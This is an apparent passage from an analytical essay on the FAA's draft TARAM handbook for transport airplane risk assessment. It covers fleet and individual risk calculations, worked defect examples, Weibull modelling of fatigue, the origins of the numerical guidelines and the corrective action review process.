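The FAA prefers to take conditional probabilities from service history or tests, then from certification analyses or simulation, and last from engineering judgment. According to the National Academies, engineers mostly fill the gaps with judgment. The committee wanted the FAA to connect TARAM's causal chains with the fault trees from certification, which are diagrams of the component failures that can combine to disable a system. Fault trees could supply some of the missing probabilities and show where two systems depend on the same part. In the draft handbook, the FAA lets engineers consult certification data but warns that its failure rates and exposure times may differ greatly from those in service. Some steps need only simple arithmetic. For example, if a backup fails unnoticed once in 100,000 hours and mechanics test it every 1,000 hours, an average of 500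 hours will have passed since the last test when the crew needs it, so the average chance that it has already failed is 10⁻⁵ × 500 = 0.005.

When one condition can lead to several unsafe outcomes, the engineer calculates the fleet risk of each and adds them. But for individual risk, the draft prescribes an average of the separate risks, weighted by how often each outcome occurs. This looks like a mistake. Suppose a failure occurs once in a million flight hours. In 10 percent of cases it leads to outcome A, which kills 80 percent of the people aboard, and in 25 percent of cases to outcome B, which kills 20 percent. By the FAA's own formula, the individual risks are 8 × 10⁻⁸ and 5 × 10⁻⁸ per hour. A passenger is exposed to both, so the total is 1.3 × 10⁻⁷, slightly above the FAA's guideline of one in ten million. The weighted average is about 5.9 × 10⁻⁸, which is below the guideline and also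 below the risk from outcome A alone, even though the possibility of outcome B can only add to that risk.

Individual risk is normally an average over all flights. If some flights are known to be more dangerous, for instance because a second system is already broken, the engineer calculates the risk on those flights instead, provided that the fleet can expect at least ten of them. This FAA threshold keeps engineers from assuming every combination of faults that is theoretically possible. If two independent faults are each present on one flight in 1,000, a fleet with 20 million flights left can expect both on 20 flights, so the engineer assumes both. A fleet with 5 million flights left can expect both on only five, so the engineer assumes only the fault that raises the risk more.

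### Best estimates instead of cautious ones

The FAA tells engineers who use TARAM not to choose deliberately pessimistic inputs, although certification engineers often do so to err on the side of safety. TARAM multiplies its inputs together, so the margins multiply too, and an engineer who doubled each of four inputs would get a risk 16 times too high. The FAA worries that inflated results would draw its limited staff away from other problems, and it warns against optimistic inputs for a similar reason.

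The FAA's use of a "best estimate" seems right for this step, even though an estimate from very little data could be called a guess, and a safety agency might be expected to guess high. The agency compares problems with each other, and if engineers guessed high, a cautious engineer's result could outrank a more serious problem that a less cautious colleague had analyzed. Engineers can still be cautious afterwards, since they may recommend action on a risk slightly below the guideline.

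### The entertainment unit that burned through its case

The FAA's first example concerns an invented airplane, the ACME 10P. A capacitor short-circuited in a control unit for the passenger entertainment system, above the cabin ceiling. It caused smoke and sparks and burned through a container designed to stop fire from spreading. The engineer found eight other short circuits on record, none of which had burned through. The fleet had flown about 8.64 million hours, so

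frequency = 9 ÷ 8,640,000 = 1.04 × 10⁻⁶ per flight hour

Three steps lead from a short circuit to an uncontrolled crash. One short circuit in nine had burned through the unit's case. After talking to senior colleagues, the engineer assumed that one burn-through in 20 would start an uncontrollable fire. The engineer gave such a fire a 90 percent chance of causing a crash because dust and other flammable material collect around the units, which the cabin crew can't easily reach.

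conditional probability = 1/9 × 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.005

The manufacturer expects to build the airplane for three more years and each airplane to fly for 30, so the last ones will retire in 33 years, or 12,053 days. On average 335 airplanes will be in service, each flying 2.1 hours a day. Their exposure comes to about 8.5 million hours, nearly the same as the fleet's past total, and the engineer can expect 8.8 more short circuits and 0.044 crashes. With the fatal injury ratio for an uncontrolled crash, which is 0.68, the fleet risk is

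1.04 × 10⁻⁶ × 2.1 × 335 × 12,053 × 0.005 × 0.68 = 0.030 weighted events

The airplane holds 78 people, so this equals 2.3 expected deaths. In practice there would probably be none. The fleet has about a 4 percent chance of a crash from this cause, and such a crash would kill 53 people on average. The individual risk is

1.04 × 10⁻⁶ × 0.005 × 0.68 = 3.5 × 10⁻⁹ per flight hour

In the example, the fleet risk is above the FAA's guideline of 0.02, and the individual risk is far below the guideline for individual risk. The condition therefore appears to warrant an airworthiness directive, with time for public comment before it is issued.

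The nine short circuits cancel out of the calculation. Nine is the numerator of the short-circuit frequency and the denominator of the burn-through probability, so the estimated risk would be the same with 90 short circuits and one burn-through. This makes the estimate less sensitive to missing reports, because an airline that replaced a dead unit without reporting it would not distort the result as long as every burn-through was reported. But it also means the estimate depends on a single burn-through in 8.64 million hours and on a guess about how often burn-throughs start fires.

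The draft contradicts itself on that guess. The text gives the chance of an uncontrollable fire as 1 in 20, but the worksheet's description of the causal chain gives it as 1 in 4. The worksheet's conditional probability of 0.005 follows from 1 in 20. Using 1 in 4 would raise it to 0.025 and make every risk five times as high.

| Result | Printed in the worksheet | Recalculated with 1 in 20 | Recalculated with 1 in 4 |
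|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected fleet risk, weighted events | 0.03 | 0.030 | 0.15 |
| The same in deaths | not given | 2.3 | 11.7 |
| Individual risk per flight hour | 3.5 × 10⁻⁹ | 3.5 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.8 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Fleet risk over 90 days, deaths | 0.029 | 0.029 | 0.15 |
| Fleet risk during the control program, weighted events | 0.003 | 0.003 | 0.015 |
| Management time | 400 days | about 4,800 days | about 960 days |

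The last three rows use the same formula over shorter periods and with the present fleet of 562 airplanes. The 90-day risk helps the FAA set priorities. The control program in the example lasts two years on average, which is one year to prepare the directive and the replacement parts plus half of the two years airlines have to install the parts. Management time is the number of days until the accumulated fleet risk would reach the guideline for a control program, which is also 0.02 weighted events here.

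The worksheet's 400 days cannot be right with either fire probability. At constant fleet size the formula gives

0.02 ÷ (1.04 × 10⁻⁶ × 2.1 × 562 × 0.005 × 0.68) ≈ 4,800 days

That is about 13 years, and it will take longer because the fleet will shrink in the meantime. If the number of airplanes fell steadily to zero over the 30 years after production ended, the risk would take about 16 years to reach 0.02. The text of the example says no adjustment for fleet size was necessary because the answer was less than three years, so the error isn't just a misprint in the worksheet. The text also gives the fleet as 704 airplanes in one place.

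The worksheet also describes the control program's risk of 0.003 as "very close" to the guideline of 0.02, which is wrong, but 0.015 would be fairly close. Perhaps an earlier version of the example used 1 in 4 throughout and someone revised only some of the entries, which may partly explain the confusion. The mistake in management time would do little harm, because the FAA uses that figure for planning and doesn't ask for high accuracy. The fire probability matters more, because at 1 in 4 the fleet risk would be more than seven times the guideline instead of one and a half times.

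The FAA requires engineers to compare each result with history, and where necessary to run the model backwards. They apply the same frequency and conditional probability to the hours already flown and see whether the model "predicts" the accidents that have happened:

frequency × past exposure × conditional probability ≈ past number of unsafe outcomes

For the entertainment unit, nine past short circuits, each with a 0.005 chance of causing a crash, give a prediction of 0.045 crashes. None had occurred, so the model passes. If the fire probability were 1 in 4, the model would predict 0.225 crashes, but there would still be an 80 percent chance of seeing none. The check therefore can't show which of the handbook's two fire probabilities is better. It works well when a model predicts several accidents and none has happened, or predicts almost none and two have happened.

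### Failures that become more likely with age

An old wing is more likely to crack than a new one, so a single frequency doesn't work for metal fatigue. The National Academies describe how the risk changes with age using the hazard function, the failure rate at a given age among parts that have survived to that age. The function is flat when the failure rate is constant.

Engineers usually model aging with a Weibull distribution, in which the share of parts that have failed by age t is

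F(t) = 1 − exp[−(t/η)^β]

The characteristic life, η, is the age by which about 63 percent have failed. The shape parameter, β, describes how the risk changes with age. A value of 1 gives a constant rate, and a value above 1 means wear-out. A value below 1 means that parts tend to fail early, as can happen with a badly made batch, in which case the engineer includes only the airplanes that have parts from it. The hazard function is

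h(t) = (β/η) × (t/η)^(β−1)

With β = 4, the hazard rises with the cube of age, so a wing that has made 40,000 flights is eight times as likely to fail on its next flight as a wing that has made 20,000. Engineers normally measure age in flights for fatigue, but calendar time suits corrosion better.

Since the airplanes in a fleet differ in age, the engineer calculates a probability for each one. For an airplane that has reached age t without failing, the chance that it will fail in the next period Δt is

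[F(t + Δt) − F(t)] ÷ [1 − F(t)]

The sum over the fleet is the expected number of airplanes that would develop the defect, which the FAA calls "defect airplanes". The engineer then uses

fleet risk = probability of non-detection × defect airplanes × conditional probability × fatal injury ratio

individual risk = probability of non-detection × hazard × conditional probability × fatal injury ratio

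The hazard used here is that of the oldest airplane at the end of the period, when the hazard is highest. The probability of non-detection is the chance that nobody finds the defect before it causes an accident or an obvious major failure. Strictly, this is another conditional probability, but the FAA lists it separately because it strongly affects the results for fatigue cracks. In the constant-rate formula, a replacement part can fail in the same way at the same rate, while in the wear-out formula, a repair permanently removes the problem from that airplane.

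Estimating both η and β takes a fair number of failures, and engineers often have only two or three. They can then assume β from experience with the material, which is called a Weibayes analysis. The FAA gives 4 for aluminum, 3 for titanium and low-strength steel, and 2.2 for high-strength steel. The characteristic life follows from the ages tᵢ of all airplanes, failed or not, and the number of failures r:

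η = [(Σ tᵢ^β) ÷ r]^(1/β)

(The draft prints the summation sign outside the root, which would give absurdly long lives.)

The formula needs the ages of airplanes that have not failed, but nobody knows whether an uninspected wing has a crack. The FAA therefore defines failure as accident-size damage, meaning a crack long enough for the structure to break under ordinary flight loads. An airline knows whether its airplane has crashed, so the engineer can count every uninspected airplane still flying as a survivor at its present age. If mechanics have found a crack, the engineer adds the time it would have needed to grow to accident size and counts the airplane as a failure at that later age. If they have inspected an airplane and found no crack, the engineer adds the time a barely detectable crack would need to reach accident size and counts the airplane as a survivor at that later age.

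The definition also keeps analysts from underestimating the risk from cracks. An undetected crack keeps growing until an ordinary load is enough to break the structure. Certification engineers calculate how long a crack can get before the structure would fail at limit load, the highest load expected in service. An analyst who considered only that length might multiply by the small chance that an airplane meets limit load, and so get a risk that is much too low.

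### The crack in the cargo airplane's wing

The FAA's second example concerns 53 cargo airplanes of an invented type, the Aves 57F. Ground staff noticed fuel leaking from the wings of three of them. Each leak came from a fatigue crack in the lower edge of the rear spar, one of the beams that run the length of the wing. The airplanes are 34.7 years old on average, make 2.4 flights a day, and will retire at about 43 years old.

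The spar is aluminum, so the engineer assumes β = 4. The cracks would have needed an estimated 5,000 more flights to grow large enough to cause an accident. With that adjustment, the characteristic life, η, is 64,180 flights. Without it, η would be 63,506, so the estimate has little effect on the result. As a rough check, an airplane of average age has made about 30,400 flights, and if all 53 had made that many, η would be 30,400 × (53/3)^(1/4), or about 62,000.

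From the individual ages, the engineer expects 3.2 airplanes to develop accident-size damage before retirement if nobody finds the cracks. The engineer puts the probability of non-detection at 0.05. A crack that grows to that size breaks the wing and kills everyone aboard, so the last two factors are both 1:

0.05 × 3.2 × 1 × 1 = 0.16 weighted events

With four people aboard, this is 0.64 expected deaths, and the fleet has about one chance in seven of losing an airplane. Over the next 90 days the fleet risk is 0.017 deaths, less than for the entertainment unit. In weighted events, however, it is about 11 times as high. The FAA converts both forms of the 90-day risk into a priority rating on a logarithmic scale and uses the higher rating:

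2 × log₁₀(deaths ÷ 2.552 × 10⁻¹⁰) or 2 × log₁₀(weighted events ÷ 1.701 × 10⁻¹²)

The wing crack gets about 18.8 and the entertainment unit about 16.7, so the cargo airplane comes first despite its small crew.

The weakest input is the probability of non-detection. The engineer chose 0.05 because leaking fuel had revealed all three cracks. Three cases are some evidence that leaks give a warning, but too few to establish that they will reveal 19 cracks in 20. If the true probability of missing a crack were 0.2, there would still be about a 50 percent chance of finding all three, and the fleet risk would be four times as high. The FAA tells engineers that they tend to overestimate this probability, since maintenance staff have historically found almost all fatigue cracks before an accident. It adds that the value can be close to 1 if a crack grows fast and could be found only by a special inspection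 that nobody is performing.

The model can be checked against the past record, which contains no accidents. The Weibayes formula fits the characteristic life so that the model reproduces the three known failures. If cracks were never detected, the model would then predict about three past accidents. With a non-detection probability of 0.05, it predicts 0.15 accidents, which fits the record well. A probability of 0.15 would also fit, with 0.45 predicted accidents, but it would triple the estimated future risk.

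The FAA treats a model as probably too pessimistic if it predicts more than 0.5 accidents where none has happened, and as certainly too pessimistic if it predicts several. This seems too strict. If the true expectation is 0.5, a fleet has a 61 percent chance of no accident, so a clean record is the likelier outcome even when the model is accurate. Even with a true expectation of two accidents, about one fleet in seven would have none. Engineers who lowered their estimates whenever a model predicted more than 0.5 accidents for a fleet with none would sometimes underestimate the risk because the fleet had been lucky.

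The wing example also uses an old guideline in several places. The National Academies recorded that the 2011 handbook used 0.02 weighted events for passenger fleets and 0.04 for other operations. The draft has only 0.02, but the proposed control program in the example is considered acceptable because its fleet risk, 0.035, is below 0.04. Under the draft's own guideline, the program would fail. The management time in the handbook is 782 days, slightly longer than the program's average of 726. With 0.02, it would be a little over 400 days, and the airline would have to repair the wings much sooner.

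The individual risk also seems to be miscalculated. The engineer measures age in flights, so the hazard should be per flight, and the FAA says that the engineer must convert the result to flight hours before comparing it with the guidelines. The worksheet multiplies a hazard of 4.2 × 10⁻⁵, given without a unit, by 0.05 and reports 2.1 × 10⁻⁶ per hour. If the hazard is per flight, the worksheet omits the conversion. These airplanes fly 6.4 hours a day in 2.4 flights, or about 2.7 hours per flight, so the correct figure would be about 7.9 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, still well above the guideline of one in ten million. The individual risk during the control program would be about 6.6 × 10⁻⁷ per hour instead of the printed 1.8 × 10⁻⁶. The example recommends considering an urgent inspection rule partly because that risk is above one in a million per hour, but the converted figure would be below that level.

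## The numerical guidelines and where they come from

In the entertainment-unit example, the engineer judged a fleet risk of 0.03 weighted events too high because the FAA's guideline is 0.02. With a guideline of 0.04, the same result would have been no reason to act. The guideline therefore matters as much as the calculation, but the FAA has explained the calculation far more fully than its choice of guidelines.

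### The values in the draft handbook

The FAA lists its guidelines in one table of the draft handbook. "Occupants" here means the people exposed to the hazard, usually as many as the airplane can carry.

| Calculated risk | Guideline | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected fleet risk | 3 deaths with 150 or more occupants; 0.02 weighted events with fewer | Helps the FAA decide whether the condition is a safety issue |
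| Uncorrected individual risk | 1 in 10 million (10⁻⁷) per flight hour | Serves the same decision, alongside fleet risk |
| Fleet risk over the next 90 days | None | Ranks problems by priority |
| Fleet risk during the control program | 3 deaths or 0.02 weighted events, divided at 150 occupants as above | Limits the risk that accumulates before airlines fix the fleet |
| The same, when the program is meant to prevent a second catastrophic accident on a passenger airline flight | 1 death or 0.0067 weighted events | Limits the risk during the initial response |
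| Individual risk during the control program | 1 in a million (10⁻⁶) per flight hour | Above this, the FAA considers urgent action and keeps passenger service to a practical minimum |
| Individual risk during the control program | 1 in 100,000 (10⁻⁵) per flight hour | Above this, the airplane should not carry commercial passengers for any period |

None of these numbers requires the FAA to act or prevents it from acting. The three deaths are a statistical expectation, and an actual fleet is unlikely to have exactly three. If every crash the defect can cause would kill all 150 people aboard, three expected deaths mean a 2 percent chance of a crash. About 49 in 50 such fleets would have no deaths from the defect, and the remaining one would have 150.

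The guideline for a control program is the same as the one for the whole remaining life of the fleet, which is strange if taken literally. Suppose a defect would cause 0.021 weighted events, at a constant rate, over the 30 years until the fleet retires. The FAA would have a reason to require a fix, but the risk would take more than 28 years to reach the guideline for the control program. The FAA deals with this by treating the guideline as a maximum and telling engineers to have the problem corrected "as soon as reasonably practical". What is practical depends on things like the supply of parts and the dates of regular maintenance, so for mild risks the guideline has little effect on the schedule.

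After a fatal crash, the affected airplanes can reach the guidelines within days. Suppose they each carry 150 people, together fly 3,000 hours a day, and have an estimated rate of one unsurvivable crash per million hours. They accumulate 0.003 weighted events a day, so they would reach the ordinary guideline in less than a week and the stricter one in just over two days. No airline could redesign and replace a part in that time. The FAA applies the stricter value to the initial response, which might be an inspection or a restriction on flying.

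The FAA does not explain why the limit is three times as strict for a second crash, but public trust may be one reason. According to the Seattle certification office's 2021 manual, as quoted by the National Academies, the FAA sometimes considers a possible "loss of public confidence" in the industry or in the FAA itself. The manual also has separate thresholds for certain high-visibility events. The stricter limit in the draft covers only passenger airline flights, so it would not have applied to a second MD-11 cargo crash after the one in Louisville, even though the Louisville crash killed 12 people on the ground.

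### Deaths and weighted events

The two forms of the fleet guideline meet at 150 occupants:

0.02 × 150 = 3

On a 300-seat airplane, three deaths equal 0.01 weighted events, so counting deaths is stricter. On a 30-seat airplane, 0.02 weighted events equal 0.6 deaths, so the weighted measure is stricter. The rule in the draft therefore always selects the stricter measure for the size of the airplane. The two priority rating formulas have the same relation, since the constant in the deaths formula is 150 times the constant in the weighted events formula.

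The FAA has a good reason to use both measures. If it counted only deaths, a 30-seat airplane could have one chance in ten of an unsurvivable crash before reaching the guideline, five times the chance the FAA accepts for a 150-seat airplane. People who live near small airports would get less protection only because they fly with fewer people. If the FAA used only weighted events, a 500-seat airplane could reach ten expected deaths before reaching the guideline.

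The 2011 handbook used one measure for each decision. According to the table that the National Academies reproduced from it, engineers used weighted events to decide whether a condition was a safety issue, and deaths to judge the control program. For passenger fleets, the old and new guidelines compare as follows, all in weighted events:

| Occupants | 2011: remaining life of the fleet | 2011: control program | 2025 draft: both |
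|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| 75 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| 150 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 300 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 500 | 0.02 | 0.006 | 0.006 |

Under the 2011 values, the FAA could decide that 0.02 weighted events over the whole remaining life of a 30-seat fleet was too much, then accept five times as much while airlines made the repair. The guideline for the repair period was three deaths, which equals 0.75 crashes of a cargo airplane with four people aboard, so it hardly limited the risk for such airplanes. The draft removes this inconsistency. It also tightens the guideline for uncorrected risk on airplanes with more than 150 seats, so the FAA may require fixes that it would not have required before.

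Neither the draft handbook nor the policy statement gives a reason for dropping the separate 2011 guideline of 0.04 for fleets outside passenger service. The FAA may have accepted more risk in cargo operations because the people aboard are mostly crew, who know more about the dangers of flying than passengers do. The deaths on the ground in Louisville are a fair argument for dropping the distinction, because the people killed there had no such knowledge.

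The wing-crack example also applies 0.04 to the control program. This matches neither version of the handbook, since the 2011 guideline for control programs was three deaths. The example may come from an intermediate version of the method.

When a hazard threatens only a few seats, the FAA tells engineers to count just the people in those seats as exposed and to apply the usual guidelines. If a defect on a 300-seat airplane could kill one person at a time, the guideline would be 0.02 weighted events with one person exposed, or 0.02 expected deaths. For a defect that could destroy the same airplane, it would be three expected deaths. The FAA would thus accept 150 times as many expected deaths from the crash as from the hazard to a single seat. This makes sense if the aim is to limit the number of fatal accidents of any size, but it is hard to defend if the aim is to save as many lives as possible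 with a limited staff.

### Why the FAA needs both fleet risk and individual risk

For a failure with a constant rate, the two measures have a simple relation:

fleet risk in weighted events = individual risk × flight hours left to the fleet

Dividing 0.02 by 10⁻⁷ gives 200,000 hours. If the affected airplanes have fewer hours than that left to fly, a growing risk will reach the individual guideline first. If they have more, it will reach the fleet guideline first. (With more than 150 occupants, the dividing line is lower, for example 100,000 hours at 300 seats.)

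Ten old airplanes that will each fly 1,000 more hours have 10,000 hours left. If a defect exposes everyone aboard to a risk of one in a million per hour, the fleet risk is 0.01 weighted events, half the guideline. An engineer who looked only at the fleet risk might take no action, although the passengers face ten times the individual guideline. The entertainment unit exceeded only the fleet guideline. Its individual risk was 3.5 per billion flight hours, but the fleet had about 8.5 million hours left, which brought the fleet risk above 0.02.

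For fleets that fly more than 20 million hours, the fleet guideline is stricter than the certification target. The fleet of 1,000 airplanes used earlier to illustrate certification would fly 90 million hours. In that time, a single failure condition that occurred once in a billion hours and always killed everyone aboard would produce 0.09 weighted events, more than four times the guideline. So a design could meet the certification target exactly and still look like a safety issue in TARAM. The FAA's instruction not to use TARAM to judge an earlier certification avoids this conflict, though the agency may not have had it in mind.

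Most affected fleets have well over 200,000 hours left, since 100 airplanes each flying 3,000 hours a year log that many in eight months. The individual guideline therefore helps decide whether a condition is a safety issue mainly for small or old fleets, and for flights known to be more dangerous than average. It is more widely useful during a control program, because its two higher levels limit how dangerous any one flight may be, even if the program is short.

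Those two levels apply only to passenger service. In the wing-crack example, the FAA notes that a freighter has no guideline for individual risk during a control program, although the engineer should still consider an urgent inspection. A cargo pilot might reasonably question this, because the crew may spend hundreds of hours a year on the affected type, far more than almost any passenger.

### Where the numbers come from

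The draft handbook's section on how the guidelines were developed is two sentences long. In it, the FAA refers to the requirements of its MSAD order and to its general risk policies, but gives no data or calculations.

According to the National Academies, the FAA said in its 2011 handbook that the values generally agreed with those some of its branches had used during a long trial of the continued operational safety program. The trial's results reportedly fitted the branches' own decisions. The FAA concluded that the guidelines were broadly consistent with the level of safety that airworthiness directives had maintained.

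The FAA's main evidence for its numbers was therefore that they roughly matched what experienced engineers were already doing. This match helps a new engineer reach roughly the decision a senior colleague would have reached, and it helps manufacturers predict the outcome. But matching past decisions doesn't show that those decisions were right. If the branches had been too tolerant of some kind of defect, guidelines that matched their decisions would be too tolerant of it as well.

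The good safety record of the period is only weak support for the guideline. The record depended on certification, pilot training, voluntary repairs by airlines and many other things besides the point at which the FAA required a fix. Fatal airline accidents are also so rare that a guideline of 0.01 or 0.04 might have led to much the same record.

The FAA also compared the guidelines with the ordinary risk of flying. From accident data for 2002 through 2006, it put a passenger's average risk of death on US transport airplanes on the order of one in 100 million (10⁻⁸) per flight hour. It described its fleet guideline as "a very general estimate of safety during this period". No published calculation derives the fleet guideline of 0.02 from this average risk, but the average helps to interpret the individual guidelines. A defect at the first individual guideline, 10⁻⁷, adds ten times the ordinary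 risk. Defects at the other two add a hundred and a thousand times the ordinary risk.

The first value also equals the rate allowed for all system failures together in the derivation of the one-in-a-billion certification target. A single defect at the individual guideline therefore uses up that entire allowance. That would be a sensible place to draw the line, but the FAA does not claim to have chosen it for this reason, and the match could be a coincidence of round numbers.

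In 2022 the National Academies criticized the FAA for not updating the handbook to reflect current airplanes and operations. The agency then had only one expert on TARAM, because the engineer who first developed it had recently retired. The committee recommended that the FAA designate several experts and make them responsible for revising the handbook, including updating its accident rates.

The FAA's draft changes which measure applies to which airplane but keeps the values 0.02, 10⁻⁷, 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁵. This may be the right decision, but if flying has become safer since 2006, the same guideline now allows a larger multiple of the ordinary risk. To keep the multiple constant, a regulator would have to lower its guidelines as accidents became rarer, and so require more fixes for smaller dangers. The FAA has not said whether it wants a fixed level of risk or a fixed multiple.

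### Other aircraft and the European approach

The guidelines apply only to transport airplanes, and not to every part of them. For problems with engines and auxiliary power units, the FAA still recommends Advisory Circular 39-8, which has its own method for identifying, analyzing, prioritizing and resolving unsafe conditions. Small airplanes, rotorcraft and propellers also have separate methods. All these methods have to express risk in units that can be converted to fatal accidents, so the FAA can compare the risk from a cracked rotor blade with the risk from a faulty flight computer, even though different engineers used different formulas.

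Different guidelines for different kinds of aircraft are easy to justify. Small private airplanes in the United States have roughly one fatal accident per 100,000 flight hours. A defect that added one fatal accident per ten million flight hours would raise their risk by about 1 percent, but it would multiply an airliner's ordinary risk by 11. If the FAA used the airline value for private airplanes, it would spend much of its time on defects that hardly affected their safety.

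Engines on transport airplanes probably have their own method because the guidance for engines came first. The need for a separate method is harder to see, since a crash is just as bad for a passenger whether an engine or a wing caused it.

EASA's guidance on corrective action links the time allowed for a fix to the size of the risk. The reasoning behind such a link is that if a regulator will accept only a fixed amount of risk from a defect, the available time is that amount divided by the rate at which the risk accumulates. The FAA's management time works in this way:

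days available = 0.02 ÷ (individual risk × hours the fleet flies per day)

Suppose 500 airplanes with fewer than 150 seats each fly eight hours a day. The fleet flies 4,000 hours daily, so the time available for a fix depends on the risk like this:

| Individual risk per flight hour | Days until the fleet reaches 0.02 weighted events |
|---|---|
| 10⁻⁸ | 500 |
| 10⁻⁷ | 50 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 5 |
| 10⁻⁵ | half a day |

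A fleet of 50 such airplanes would have ten times as long at each level. The danger to a passenger is the same in both fleets, but the smaller one takes longer to accumulate the same chance of a crash. A regulator that set the acceptable risk for each airplane rather than the whole fleet would give both fleets the same deadline. With its approach, the FAA puts its effort where a crash is most likely, but it lets people in small fleets fly with a known defect for longer.

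### Why a high risk can be acceptable for a short time

An individual risk of one in a million per flight hour is a thousand times the certification target for a catastrophic failure condition. The FAA would refuse to certify a design with that risk but lets it fly once it is in service, which may seem inconsistent.

The usual answer is that harm depends on the failure rate multiplied by the exposure time. For an airplane that flies 90,000 hours in its life, a failure condition exactly at the target rate adds a lifetime risk of about 9 in 100,000. A defect with a thousand times that rate adds the same risk if the airline repairs it within 90 flight hours, or about 11 days of normal use. If the airplane has a hundred failure conditions at the target rate, those 11 days add about 1 percent to its lifetime risk from system failures. A design with the defect built in would have the high rate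 for all 90,000 hours, so the FAA can reject it at certification and still allow a short period for repairs without contradicting itself.

Stopping the flights also causes harm, including deaths, because mechanics who work in a hurry make mistakes and some stranded passengers will drive. US roads have a little over one death per 100 million vehicle miles. At 500 miles an hour, an airplane with an individual risk of one in a million per hour would have about 0.2 deaths per 100 million passenger miles, and at one in 100,000 it would have two. This comparison is rough and the FAA doesn't make it, but it suggests that driving the same distance becomes safer than flying somewhere between the FAA's two levels for passenger service.

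One objection is that passengers haven't agreed to the extra risk and usually don't know about it. They probably assume that the airplane meets the standard to which the FAA certified it. The FAA could reply that nobody can eliminate unknown defects, so every passenger already accepts some risk from them, and that a three-hour flight at one in a million per hour carries a risk of only three in a million. I think this shows that the extra risk is small, but not that passengers have consented to it. The FAA's upper limit helps, because multiplying rate by time would otherwise justify extremely dangerous flights as long as there were few of them.

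The risk also falls unevenly on passengers and crew. At one in a million per hour, a passenger who spends 12 hours on the affected type faces a risk of about 1 in 83,000. A pilot who flies it for 900 hours a year during a two-year control program faces about 1 in 560. The fleet guideline prevents a pilot in a large fleet from accumulating that much risk, because the whole fleet could fly only 20,000 hours before reaching 0.02 weighted events. But three airplanes flying 3,000 hours a year each would stay below that limit for the full two years. Urgent action at one in a million per hour is therefore most important for the crews of small fleets, and the FAA has no guideline that would call for it on freighters.

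The FAA also judges each defect separately. The National Academies found no documentation on when or how engineers should add up the risks from several open problems on one airplane type. Three defects with individual risks of 4 × 10⁻⁷ would together exceed one in a million, although none would reach the level for urgent action alone. If the FAA left 50 conditions uncorrected because each was just below 0.02 weighted events, together they would amount to almost one expected crash.

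It may well be true that few conditions are that close to the limit and that airlines correct many of them voluntarily, but the FAA would have to add up the risks to know. It could easily keep a running total for each type, because the MSAD order already requires engineers to record the fleet and individual risk of every condition they analyze.

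## From a risk figure to an airworthiness directive

An airline doesn't have to act on a risk calculation alone. The engineer first takes the finished calculation to a corrective action review board. If the board recommends a directive, the FAA starts a separate process to write one.

### Who sits on the board

Each FAA certification branch runs its own boards. The branch manager and a technical advisor co-chair the meeting, and a program manager sets the agenda and records the decisions. The FAA requires at least three engineers besides the one who presents the case. One must have experience with the hazard, and the other two add different technical backgrounds. The offices responsible for flight tests, aircraft operation and maintenance, and factory oversight each send someone too.

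The engineer presents the hazard, the risk analysis, the causes, any similar past incidents and the effect of earlier fixes. Someone who did not perform the risk analysis must check it first. If a manufacturer did the analysis under an agreement with the FAA, the branch must verify it but can decide how thoroughly. FAA engineers who do their own analysis still need data from manufacturers and airlines. In 2022 the National Academies found no explicit agreements requiring these companies to supply data for TARAM, so engineers could not count on getting it on time or in a consistent form.

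The board tries to reach a consensus, and if its members disagree, the branch manager decides. The MSAD order mentions "voting participants" but has no rule for counting votes. An engineer can bring a case without a manager's permission as long as a senior colleague supports it. This is useful because a manager who disliked a case could otherwise keep it from the board.

### Why two-thirds of the guideline is enough

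The board must review any case whose calculated risk is above two-thirds of a guideline. For fleet risk, that threshold is about 0.013 weighted events for an airplane with fewer than 150 occupants and two expected deaths for a larger one. For individual risk, it is about 6.7 × 10⁻⁸ per flight hour. The board must also review every proposed directive, whatever the calculated risk, and any plan to depart from a foreign authority's directive for technical reasons.

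The FAA does not explain the fraction in the order. It is probably meant to allow for error. If an engineer underestimates by a third a risk that is exactly at the guideline, the estimate will be two-thirds of the guideline. The FAA also recommends a sensitivity study for uncertain risks above this level. In this study, the engineer repeats the calculation with high and low values for one or two doubtful inputs.

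However, many errors are larger than a third. In the entertainment unit example, the engineer guessed that one burn-through in 20 would start an uncontrollable fire, which gave a fleet risk of 0.030. A guess of one in 50 would have given 0.012, and the engineer could have recorded the reason and closed the case without a board. Only one burn-through had ever occurred, so there was little evidence for choosing between the two guesses. The FAA could catch more of these cases by sending a board any case whose high estimate exceeded the guideline, but boards would then have to meet more often.

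### Reasons besides risk

The board may depart from the guidelines in what the FAA calls "rare situations". The order doesn't list acceptable reasons, but it keeps unrelated considerations out of the calculation. An engineer who thinks a repair is too expensive must tell the board so, and must not choose a lower conditional probability to get the same result. This is a good rule because the members can argue about a stated cost but might never notice a biased input.

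In the draft handbook, the FAA says that risk should be the primary consideration, but it also expects the board to consider how much confidence the calculation deserves. For the entertainment unit, whose fleet risk was only one and a half times the guideline, the FAA notes that mitigating circumstances could have changed the engineer's recommendation, but it found none.

When the board recommends action on a risk below the guideline, the minutes are enough of a record, but if it decides not to act on a risk above the guideline, the branch manager must sign a memo accepting the risk. The stricter rule makes sense because wrongly deciding not to act can kill people. But the FAA only requires the minutes to be available within its certification service, so outsiders can't easily find out how often boards depart from the guideline.

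### The possible outcomes

The remedy depends on the cause. The FAA requires a structured causal analysis if the cause is unclear, the case has attracted public attention, the problem involves software or several systems, or an earlier fix has failed. Some causes, such as poor supervision in a factory, lie in an organization rather than a part. A directive to airlines would not remove such a cause, so the engineer refers it to the office that oversees the organization.

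The board can choose among several kinds of action.

| Outcome | Effect on operators | Public comment |
|---|---|---|
| No action | None | None |
| Special airworthiness information bulletin | Advice that they may ignore | None |
| Directive after public notice | Legal duty | Before the FAA adopts the rule |
| Immediately adopted rule | Legal duty | After the FAA adopts the rule |
| Emergency directive | Legal duty from the moment they receive it | Usually when the FAA later publishes it as a rule |

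The FAA normally publishes a proposal, takes public comments, usually for 45 days, answers them and then issues the final rule. Federal law lets an agency skip the advance notice if it has good cause, such as a danger that can't wait. The FAA did this in *Airworthiness Directives; CFM International S.A. Turbofan Engines* (2018), after a fan blade broke in flight and debris from the engine punctured the cabin. The directive required repeated inspections of the fan blades in all CFM56-7B engines, a type used on the Boeing 737. Its label, "Final rule; request for comments", marks a rule adopted immediately.

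### How the FAA sets the deadline

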